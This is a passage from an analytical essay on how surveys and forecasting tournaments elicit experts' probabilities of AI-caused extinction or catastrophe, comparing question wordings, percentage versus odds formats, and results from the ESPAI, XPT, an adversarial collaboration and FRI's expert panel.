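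Zhang's 2019 survey is evidence against an effect that large. It used the same five categories and got a median of 2%. If respondents had put a weight of 20% on the equal split, which gives 20% to each category, nobody would have answered below 4%. A typical respondent who answered 2% can have given it a weight of at most 10%, even if they believed the risk was zero.

The same account could explain why the direct questions got higher answers. A yes-or-no question has two categories, so the equal split is 50% instead of 20%. If the equal split has a weight of 24%, an average belief of 5.5% would produce both of the 2023 means: 9% on the overall-impact question and 16.2% on the general version. But this bias can't affect everyone equally, because then nobody would answer the general version with less than 12%, and half the respondents gave 5% or less. The bias would have to come mostly from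 a minority, perhaps people who type 50 because they have no idea.

Requiring the answers to add up to 100% could also lower them. On the overall-impact question, every point for "extremely bad" comes out of the other four categories, while someone who types 30% for extinction in an empty box doesn't have to consider what is left for good outcomes. Support theory suggests that if people judged each of the five outcomes separately, their answers would often total more than 100%, and they would have to scale them down. For scaling alone to turn 16.2% into 9%, the original answers would have to total 180%, which seems high for only five categories.

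None of these explanations fits the 2022 results well. The wording and format were practically the same as in 2023, but the means were 14% for "extremely bad" and 15.7% for the general version, a gap of only 1.7 points. The gap widened by 5.5 points in fourteen months, which is more than twice the standard error of that change even with the small 2022 samples. A format effect should have appeared in both years. The change may be due to the many people who left the 2022 survey without answering the overall-impact question, or to the new order of questions in 2023, but neither explanation is well supported.

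A missing category can distort answers too. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post, criticises a question that made respondents choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, with no way to reject all three. The ESPAI's overall-impact question doesn't share this flaw, because its categories run from extremely good to extremely bad with a neutral one in the middle. But it has only one category for everything from a permanent dictatorship to extinction. Fox and Clemen's account predicts that splitting that category into three would raise the total probability respondents give to those outcomes.

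### How much wording changes the timelines

The survey's questions about when AI will reach human level show how much wording can matter. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats describe the same belief, but the 50% point was 17 years away for respondents who gave years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities. There was a difference in the same direction in the earlier waves.

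The gap between forecasts for tasks and occupations is much wider. Some respondents got a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and others got one about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is a complicated task or a collection of tasks, so HLMI should come no earlier than full automation of labor. Yet the 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, and the gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

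The team calculates these dates by fitting curves to people's answers, but the curve fitting doesn't cause the gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw 2023 answers, and their medians differ just as sharply.

| Median answer in 2023 | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (full automation of labor) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
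| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

A former AI Impacts employee considers several explanations in *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Respondents may have taken "task" to mean something narrow and well specified, or purely mental. They may have thought about when businesses will actually replace workers, although the survey told them to consider only feasibility. The question about high-level machine intelligence also told respondents to assume no major disruption to science. The writer doubts that this explains much, because most respondents probably didn't read the wording so closely.

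The examples respondents considered first may also have affected their answers. Before the question about all occupations, they considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Before the question about all tasks, they considered four tasks from a list of 39, most of which were much easier. Respondents expected surgery and AI research to take longer to automate than any task on the list. This resembles unpacking, since naming difficult jobs makes it easier to think of reasons why full automation is far off. The tasks were assigned at random, so the post suggests checking whether people who got harder ones gave later dates for HLMI.

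These framing effects are a reason for caution about the catastrophe questions. Within the survey, the median probability of catastrophe differed between wordings by at most a factor of two, about as much as the HLMI date differed depending on whether respondents named years or probabilities. Switching from tasks to occupations had a much larger effect, which recurred in all three waves and, like the effect of the control version, went in a logically inconsistent direction. A question can therefore produce similar results in every wave even if a slightly different question would have produced very different ones.

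Adamczewski notes that a strict reader might call expert opinion on timelines "undefined or unstable". He combines the forecasts for tasks and occupations into one, which reaches 50% probability in 2073, because readers will otherwise choose the number they like. He found seven academic articles that cited either date, and six of them gave only the earlier date, which was for tasks.

Some changes in wording make little difference. In 2023 the team asked researchers how much priority AI safety research should get, and for half of them it added research on bias to the examples of such research. The two halves gave practically the same answers.

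### Whether similar medians show robustness

Grace argues that the 5% finding is robust because all four catastrophe questions got similar answers. She also argues that answers to the narrower questions set a minimum for the broader one. If some respondents give at least a 5% chance to catastrophe within 100 years, and others give at least a 5% chance to catastrophe through loss of control, then the group as a whole must give at least a 5% chance to catastrophe of any kind at any time.

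That reasoning would be sound if respondents were consistent. But the control version had a median of 10%, so by the same reasoning the general version's median should be at least 10%, and it was 5%. When people rate a narrower outcome as more likely than the broader one that includes it, their estimate for the narrower outcome can't serve as a minimum for the broader one.

The simpler argument, that the four wordings produced similar medians, is better, but it covers only what the team varied. The wordings differ in the cause of the catastrophe, the time limit, the assumption about HLMI and the format of the answer. None separates extinction from other terrible outcomes, and all ask for percentages, which may inflate small probabilities. An error that affects all four questions equally would leave their medians just as similar.

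The medians also make the answers to the four questions look more alike than they are, because so many people answer 5%. The highest mean is more than twice the lowest.

Still, on every question, at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more, despite real differences in what the questions covered. This is decent evidence that the typical respondent, asked for a percentage, gives a noticeable probability to AI causing something terrible and lasting. It isn't evidence that they give 5% to extinction, because the description of the outcome is ambiguous in all four versions of the question.

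The questions also share the existential-risk perspective to which Thomas Dietterich objected. He also criticised the instruction to assume HLMI, as Scientific American reported. The instruction doesn't seem to have inflated the answers, since the question that included it got the lowest mean of the four. A broader worry is that the survey's many alarming scenarios might have raised respondents' estimates. Before any mention of extinction, about half of the 2023 respondents rated their concern about eleven scenarios, including deepfakes, engineered viruses and AI systems with the wrong goals. The rest went on to the overall-impact question without seeing them. If the scenarios raised estimates, the two halves should differ. With about 1,350 people in each, a difference of four percentage points in the share giving at least 5% would be detectable, but Grace and colleagues haven't reported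 this comparison.

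## Why small probabilities are hard to elicit

Someone who considers the risk from AI negligible might still write 5%. Comparing the ESPAI's four catastrophe questions can't reveal this, because all of them asked for percentages. The main evidence that this could matter is an experiment with members of the public, whose median estimate of the risk fell by a factor of 600,000 when researchers changed how they asked for it.

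### How a tiny probability can turn into 5%

People tend to think of percentages in whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies, such as 3 in 10,000, may work better for anything below 1%, where percentages need decimals.

People answering in whole numbers may be reluctant to use zero. The instructions in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, defined 0% as certainty that something will never occur. Anyone with any doubt then has to choose a larger number, with little to guide the choice.

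Some ESPAI respondents evidently used decimals. The spread of answers to the 100-year version suggests quartiles of 0.1% and 20%, which would mean that about a quarter of the 655 researchers who answered it gave 0.1% or less.

Because the scale stops at zero, errors in reporting small probabilities also tend to raise the mean. Suppose everyone believes the risk is 1%, but a third of them answer five points too high, a third aim five points too low, and the rest report 1%. Nobody can write −4%, so the answers are 6%, 0% and 1%. The mean is 2.3%, more than twice what everyone believes, but the median is still 1%. Careless answers are therefore a better explanation for the ESPAI's high means than for its 5% median. If one respondent in ten typed a random number between 0 and 100, the mean would rise by about five points.

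Respondents may also use a percentage in place of a word, such as 5% to mean "small, but not nothing". Researchers may choose 5% for anything they consider unlikely because it is the usual cut-off in statistical tests. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that many people who answer 50% are using the phrase "fifty-fifty" to say they have no idea.

Answers of 50% that mean "no idea" can't explain the median on the overall-impact question, where only about 10% of the 2023 respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of 25% or more. Even if all of them had meant "no idea", 53% of the remaining respondents would still have given it 5% or more. Such answers could affect the results of the direct questions more. If a tenth of the people who answered the general version wrote 50 because they had no idea, excluding them would lower the mean from 16.2%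 to 12.4% and the share giving at least 10% from 47% to 41%.

Ezra Karger is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, Khan wanted to be an optimist and err on the low side, and answered, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." It's hard to tell whether she believed the risk was about 15% or was trying to sound mildly reassuring.

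Asking about an unlikely event may make it seem likelier. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with FRI, explains that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but overweight them once prompted to consider them. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* describes a similar mismatch between what people say and do. Participants repeatedly chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20 points. They chose as if the larger loss were rarer than it was, but overestimated its frequency when asked for a number. A researcher could therefore say 5% and keep working as if the risk were zero, and neither the number nor the behaviour would establish what they believe.

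Mathematical training may not do much to prevent errors with small probabilities. In a 1948 experiment, Malcolm Preston and Philip Baratta auctioned gambles to volunteers, and professors of mathematics, statistics and psychology overvalued long shots, as students did. But overpaying for a long shot isn't quite the same mistake as overstating its probability.

### Percentages against odds

FRI ran its experiment alongside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting exercise that Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The participants were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and specialists in various risks. For comparison, FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants.

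The graduates first gave percentages. Their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, so the graduates' answers didn't look strange.

FRI then went back to the same group with a different kind of question. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including these:

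- a coin landing tails (1 in 2)
- dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000)
- a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million)

After seeing the list, they filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of human extinction by 2100. They did the same for individual risks such as AI.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | How many times lower |
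|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both gaps are nearly six orders of magnitude. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-30-million chance means about 270. A government would treat AI as an emergency if it trusted the first estimate, but would put its money into other problems if it trusted the second.

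The ratio between the two risks hardly changed. The median for AI was two fifths of the median for all causes when people gave percentages, and half of it when they gave odds. This suggests that the graduates had some idea of how AI compares with other dangers but almost no idea how large any of them are. Karger similarly thinks that people who name a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000.

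The medians don't show how many people changed their answers substantially. Someone who wrote 0% and later "1 in 100 million" may have held the same opinion throughout. If nearly half of the group had started at zero, a few people moving down from 2% would have been enough to bring the median close to zero. Karger describes a much broader shift, but the drop in the median is still a poor measure of how much a typical person's answer changed.

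### Whether the odds correct an error or create one

The graduates may have overstated the risk when they gave percentages, and the list of rare events may have helped them say what they really thought. Or the list may have acted as an anchor, pulling their estimates towards its numbers even if those had nothing to do with the question. People who have just read about lightning deaths and future presidents might conclude that the researchers expect a very small number, especially when the same researchers are asking them for a second time.

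Karger told 80,000 Hours about a follow-up that supports the second explanation. FRI removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability still on it. They may have badly misjudged the risk, or they may have wanted to say that it was as low as a risk can be. In the second case, "1 in 30 million" is as much a figure of speech as "fifty-fifty". English speakers similarly say "one in a million" about things they don't expect to happen, usually without estimating a probability.

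Mistakes about tiny risks mostly push percentage answers up, because a percentage can't go below zero. Asking for odds of "1 in X" can skew answers downward, because X has no upper limit and every extra zero makes the stated risk ten times smaller. People also misread odds. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* warns that some readers think a 1-in-700 chance is higher than a 1-in-500 chance because 700 is the larger number.

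There is also reason to think the odds answers were far too low. Both the experts and the superforecasters in the XPT put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. Karger thinks past frequencies help most in estimating this risk. The graduates' estimate of 1 in 15 million was supposed to cover every cause, including natural ones, yet it is 600 times lower. Even if the XPT estimate of natural risk were a hundred times too high, the graduates' estimate would still be too low, without counting any risk from nuclear war, engineered viruses or AI.

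This doesn't show that the 2% is right, because the truth, or what people would believe after careful thought, could lie anywhere in the wide range between the two answers.

Reference odds can improve an estimate, sometimes by raising it. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning, and raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. The right answer was around 1 in 50,000. But Rodriguez could compare stings with lightning because she knew something about both. Nobody has comparable experience of extinction, so a person estimating its probability has less basis for deciding whether to go higher or lower, and may just move towards the reference odds.

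*Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) examined another case in which seeing small numbers lowers people's estimates. People judge an outcome to be less likely after learning the probability of each route to it, even though those probabilities add up to the outcome's total probability. The researchers reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers produced much of the effect. They suspected that these people had misunderstood the numbers. Anyone who repeats FRI's experiment should therefore publish the full distribution of answers, to show whether most people's estimates shifted or only some did.

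The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from its result which change mattered. Readers debated this in the comments on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the post that introduced the XPT results, and suggested ways to separate the two effects. One was to keep the rare events but write them as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning. Another was to keep the odds but use common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or death in a car accident (1 in 100). The format would be responsible if the answers stayed tiny beside the common events, and the examples would be responsible if the answers stayed tiny only beside the rare ones, whatever the format.

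Neither result would show which answers are more accurate. To test accuracy, researchers need to ask about events whose frequency they know but most people don't, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. When Karger was interviewed, Pavel Atanasov, who works with FRI, was leading such an experiment. With a few hundred participants so far, some ways of asking had produced more accurate estimates than others, but Karger wasn't sure the result would last. He also proposed moving gradually to harder questions, such as how likely lightning will be to kill a random person in 50 years' time, where a past frequency exists but is less relevant.

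Other methods give people a starting point for estimating a tiny probability. Morris mentions asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one. Stan Pinsent, a reader of Morris's post, suggested having people first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. Pinsent also expected most errors to be overestimates, because people rarely think about chances as small as 0.000001% and would be more likely to report one as 0.001% than the reverse.

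### What experts do with numbers below 1%

Nobody seems to have published a version of the odds experiment with AI researchers. When Karger gave his interview, FRI hadn't tried it on experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee commenting on the XPT announcement thought it would affect these groups less than the public, since most of the experts had already formed considered opinions and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter agreed, but pointed out that an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude would still be large. If the effect on AI researchers were only two orders of magnitude, a 5% estimate would become 1 in 2,000.

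In newer surveys, experts don't treat 1% as the smallest possible answer. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's estimates depended heavily on the date and on how quickly AI improves by 2030.

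| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimates as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, without specifying a scenario. So at least half of the panel was willing to give a probability of 0.3% or less for a catastrophe by 2030. People who used 5% simply to mean "unlikely" would not have produced the 125-fold range in the table.

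However, the panel had an advantage over the ESPAI's respondents because it saw several dates and scenarios together, which encourages people to spread their answers out. Each ESPAI respondent answered only one direct question. The panel's 10% might also be much smaller in odds format.

Grace's team could test whether asking for odds changes the answers by randomly assigning respondents to two groups. One would answer the general version of the question in odds, without examples, and the other would answer in percentages. With about 660 people in each group, a difference of five or six percentage points in the share who put the risk above 1% would be distinguishable from chance.

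### Grace's replies

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that people who say 5% mean a much smaller chance. The most direct is that "it's hard to see how you would get to 5%" from a real estimate of 0.0001%, since someone who felt obliged to enter a whole number would naturally write 0 or 1.

This rules out rounding as an explanation, but people may still be using numbers as words. Someone who wants to say "small, but not nothing" isn't rounding, and 5 expresses that as well as 1. The college graduates' answers are a problem for Grace here. At least half of them wrote 5% or more for extinction from any cause, and at least half later wrote 1 in 15 million or less. A fair number of people probably gave both answers. The two groups could in theory be different people, if everyone at 5% or above stood by that answer and everyone else dropped to almost nothing, but that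 would be quite a coincidence.

Grace adds in a footnote that many of the 0% and 1% answers might really stand for tiny fractions of a percent, which she says wouldn't affect the median and would barely affect the mean. She is right about the mean, since it would fall by only a quarter of a percentage point if a quarter of the respondents wrote 1% and meant zero. She is also right about the median, provided that the people who wrote 5% meant 5%.

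She also asks whether 10% means less than 2%, and what 50% means, if 5% really means less than 1%. Many respondents gave these higher numbers, and it would be odd if all of them meant minuscule ones. It would also be odd if many people's real estimates were above 10% while hardly anyone's were around 5%.

The first half of this is Grace's strongest point. A researcher might write 5 to mean "practically never", but 20 or 30 is much harder to explain that way. Khan's 15% is a reason not to be completely confident of this, and some of the fifties may mean "no idea", but someone who has no idea whether AI will destroy humanity doesn't consider the risk negligible either. The second half is weaker. Opinion could really be divided between people who dismiss the risk and people who take it seriously, with relatively few in between. The fives could also be a mixture, with some people meaning one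 in twenty and others meaning almost nothing. The median would then be unreliable even if many of them did mean one in twenty.

Grace also notes that the effect of the odds format was extreme and surprising and, to her knowledge, has appeared only once. She adds that even if the effect proved common, including among people with a highly quantitative education, whether the lower answers were more reliable would be a separate question. That is fair, and the comparison with natural extinction risks suggests that they were not. But this doesn't make the percentages reliable. If a person's answer can change by a factor of several hundred thousand, neither number is a good record of a settled belief. Hardly anyone has looked for the effect, so the lack of replications doesn't show whether AI researchers' answers are as changeable as the public's.

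People who had thought more about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who had thought little about it, with a median of 9% against 5% on the direct questions. Grace argues that they should have given lower estimates if seeing other examples of rare events lowered people's estimates permanently.

As with the similar pattern in Field's survey, researchers may think more about AI because they are already worried. Thinking about AI also doesn't give them practice with small probabilities. Most of the estimates an interested researcher sees are percentages, which could reinforce the habit of answering in whole numbers. Still, the argument counts against treating 5% as just a thoughtless reaction to an unfamiliar question, since people familiar with the question don't give lower estimates. The superforecasters' answers are similar evidence. After four months on the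 subject, their median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.38%, far below 5% but more than 100,000 times the graduates' 1 in 30 million.

The ESPAI also asks how much priority AI safety research should have, which respondents can answer without estimating a probability. In 2023, 70% wanted it to have a higher priority. That would be strange if most of them put the chance of extinction at one in several million, although safety research also deals with much smaller harms.

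### If some of the fives don't mean 5%

The number of respondents who would have to be misreporting their beliefs can be calculated from the 2023 answers to the overall-impact question. Grace and colleagues report that 57.8% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of 5% or more and 38% gave them 10% or more, so 19.8%, or about 535 people, answered from 5% to just under 10%.

Let *m* be the fraction of those 535 people whose real estimate was far below 5%. The share of all respondents whose real estimate was at least 5% is then 57.8% − *m* × 19.8%, which drops below one half once *m* exceeds 0.39. So if roughly two in five of the 535, about 210 people, answered 5% to mean "almost certainly not", the median belief was below 5%.

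How far below depends on what everyone else meant. The table takes "far smaller" to mean practically zero.

| Who meant practically zero | Real estimate at least 5% | Real estimate at least 10% | Median belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody who wrote more than 0% | 58% | 38% | 5% |
| Two in five of those who answered from 5% to just under 10% | Just under 50% | 38% | Slightly below 5% |
| All of those who answered from 5% to just under 10% | 38% | 38% | Probably 2% or lower |
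| Two in five of those who answered from 5% to just under 10%, and everyone who answered below 5% | Just under 50% | 38% | Practically zero |
| Two in five of those who answered from 5% to just under 25% | 39% | 27% | Probably 2% or lower |

The fourth case is the most uncomfortable for anyone who relies on the median. Grace accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. If every answer below 5% did, along with two in five of the 5% answers, the median researcher would consider the risk negligible. Assuming this of every answer below 5% is extreme, since some people who write 2% or 3% surely mean it.

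A milder error could also bring the median below 5%. The same two in five might believe the risk is 3% or 4% and have rounded up to a more familiar number. The median belief would then be 3% or 4%, which is too close to 5% for the difference to matter in practice.

In most of these cases, the share who gave at least 10% would still be 38%. For that share to fall to 10%, nearly three quarters of the roughly 1,030 people in it would have to believe the risk is below 10%. Some of those who wrote exactly 10 may well have rounded up from 7 or 8, but they would still be taking the risk seriously. Mistaken answers of 5 would have little effect on the mean, which would have fallen from 9% to about 8.6% if two in five of the people who wrote 5 had written 0 instead.

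## What smaller, more intensive forecasting studies find

If the ESPAI's 5% comes from hasty answers to a vague question, it should shrink when experts get precise definitions, rewards for good forecasts and months to debate. FRI came closest to testing this with its forecasting tournament, the XPT. The AI experts ended at a median of 3% for literal extinction by 2100, not far below the ESPAI figure. But the superforecasters, who followed the same procedure, ended at 0.38%.

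### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. FRI contacted research organisations, university departments and companies, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied, and analysts chose the experts based on their publications and work history. The experts included 32 AI specialists, 15 people who study risks to humanity in general, and 33 specialists in biological, nuclear or climate risks.

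Participants forecast in four stages:

1. They worked alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and revised their forecasts.
3. FRI merged these into mixed teams, which debated the questions again.
4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

At every stage they also explained their reasoning in writing, and FRI gave cash prizes to those whose teammates found their explanations most useful.

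FRI spent about six months on definitions, some of which ran to three pages. In the XPT, extinction meant a world population below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years. If AI systems killed everyone except 10,000 people in a reserve, the ESPAI's direct questions would cover the outcome, but the XPT would not count it as extinction.

Rewarding accuracy is difficult when nobody will know the answer until 2100. For questions about the near future, FRI set money aside to pay accurate forecasters in 2024 and 2030. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' answers. Karger told 80,000 Hours that in an experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people paid this way forecast short-run events about as well as people paid for accuracy, and better than people with no incentive. However, the XPT's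 headline figures are the participants' own beliefs about the risk, and no money depended on those. The tournament therefore tests the effects of time, definitions and argument better than it tests the effect of pay.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives the medians for the superforecasters and AI experts.

| Group | AI-caused extinction by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 |
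|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| 29 AI experts (30 for catastrophe) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 12% |
| 15 general existential risk specialists | – | – | 4.75% | – |

The experts' medians are much less precise than they look. With 29 answers, a 95% interval for the median runs from about the tenth to the twentieth ranked answer. Apart from two very low answers, the AI experts' estimates ranged from about 0.1% to nearly 100%, with roughly equal numbers between 0.1% and 1%, between 1% and 10%, and above 10%. The interval for their 3% median therefore probably runs from about 1% to about 10%. The general specialists' median of 4.75% comes from even fewer people, so the difference between the two medians is little evidence that the groups disagree.

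The superforecasters disagreed among themselves even more. At least a tenth of them, answering in percentages, put the risk by 2100 below 1 in 5 million. Whatever its effect on college graduates, the percentage format evidently doesn't stop practised forecasters from giving tiny probabilities.

### What four months of argument changed

In their first, private forecasts, the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6 only because the experts lowered their forecasts, since the superforecasters' small decrease would have widened it. The experts' median went from 12 times the superforecasters' to eight times.

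Karger doesn't put much weight on this convergence. The forecasts weren't independent, and news about AI during those months, rather than the debate, may have changed people's minds. Dropout is also a problem, since 51% of the experts left early, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thinks this matters for measuring persuasion, because people who leave can't update, but is less concerned about the final medians. The median for extinction by 2100 covers 29 of the 32 AI experts, so it presumably includes the last forecasts of some who left early.

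The quality of the discussion varied a lot. Karger recalls experts who based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2120 at 10%. Superforecasters replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence, and neither side made further progress.

In their journal article, Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, and did so more freely when they couldn't be proved wrong until much later. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. That would also happen if the two sides really disagree only about the distant future. The worried participants also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts, which fits the article's explanation better.

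The change within the expert group is the most useful result for testing the suspicion about hasty answers. Months of argument at most halved their estimate. If ESPAI respondents reacted the same way, their 5% would fall to 2.5%, a real reduction but much smaller than the one the odds format produced. The comparison is imperfect because the XPT experts had precise definitions and background reading from the start, so their 6% wasn't a hasty answer. The reading also listed earlier estimates of the risk, including one of 5%, which could have kept some people near that number.

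### Setting 3% beside 5%

The XPT's 3% covers only extinction by 2100, so it is not directly comparable with the ESPAI's 5%. Someone who gives extinction by 2100 a 3% chance must give the outcome in the ESPAI's general version at least 3%, and more if they see any risk after 2100 or any chance that humanity loses control but survives.

The XPT forecasts suggest that asking about disempowerment as well as extinction could make a big difference. The AI experts thought a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity was four times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters nearly six times. One argument against extinction was that millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. That argument doesn't apply to disempowerment. On the ESPAI's general question, the XPT's AI experts would quite possibly have given a median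 of 5% or more.

Different people answered the XPT and ESPAI questions, and the XPT group had volunteered for a tournament about existential risk. Dividing 3 by 5 therefore doesn't show that extinction makes up 60% of the ESPAI figure.

A survey after the tournament seems to match the ESPAI's overall-impact question more closely, because it also told people to assume that very advanced AI will exist. Participants had to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or transforms the world as profoundly, arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who took this survey gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a median of 1%, compared with 0.225% in the tournament, and the AI experts gave 6%, compared with 2%. For extinction by 2200, the superforecasters gave 3%, which is not far from the ESPAI's 5%, and the AI experts gave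 7%.

The survey question, as Hadshar quotes it, is about the probability of human extinction and doesn't name AI as the cause. The survey's figures, 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts as a whole, match what the same groups had already given in the tournament for extinction by 2100 from all causes. If participants took the question literally, the assumption of advanced AI may not have raised their estimates at all. They may well have understood the question to be about AI, but the fourfold increase is too uncertain to use as a correction for the ESPAI's assumption about HLMI.

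### Two groups chosen because they disagree

A common complaint about the XPT was that its participants covered too many subjects to examine any of them thoroughly. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 that dealt only with AI. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why.

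The team recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were very concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the wider effective altruism community recommended the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on background reading, forecasts, written debate and video calls, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

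At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.1% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said that the project's arguments weren't what had changed their estimates. The team chose people for their disagreement, so these medians don't represent any wider population, but they do show that estimates in either camp can change little after a great deal of careful thought.

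Rosenberg and colleagues take this as moderate evidence that the disagreement doesn't come from poor engagement, partly because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. One reader replied that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the concerned side's list, that survival requires many things to go right. Even so, 80 hours is about 300 times as long as the median ESPAI respondent spent on the questionnaire.

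The groups also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds, and hoped to find some that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

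The result most relevant to the ESPAI concerns deadlines. When the team asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including large falls in population and very low well-being, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The sceptics' figure is 250 times their estimate for 2100. Part of the increase comes from the wider set of outcomes, but the sceptics also expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future much later, in 2450, while the concerned group expected this by 2045.

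The ESPAI's general version has no deadline, so a respondent who thinks like these sceptics could answer well above 5% without being worried about this century. But adding a 100-year limit hardly lowered the ESPAI's answers, so either few respondents think this way or many ignored the limit.

The collaboration defined "existential catastrophe" as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is below $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI systems permanently rule a large population with a booming economy wouldn't count, although it might well count as the disempowerment that the ESPAI asks about. The concerned group's 20% therefore excludes some outcomes that could be included in the ESPAI's 5%.

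### A standing panel of experts

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, has more participants and takes less of each person's time. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a group of 339 experts who make forecasts every month: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. FRI looked for highly cited researchers, prominent economists, technical staff at leading companies and influential policy experts. It also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

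Twenty of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel includes some of the company researchers whom the ESPAI may miss. But LEAP's results can't be used to check the ESPAI's figure for AI researchers in general, because more than half of the experts are economists or policy specialists, and FRI picked its experts for their standing, not at random.

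LEAP's May–June 2026 wave on major risks also reported no forecast of extinction. It asked about the same kind of catastrophe as the XPT. The median expert gave 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, compared with the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022 without any assumption about speed. LEAP's experts are thus less alarmed even in the rapid scenario, despite four more years of striking progress in AI. The most likely reason is recruitment, since about 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, while LEAP draws on a wider range of professions.

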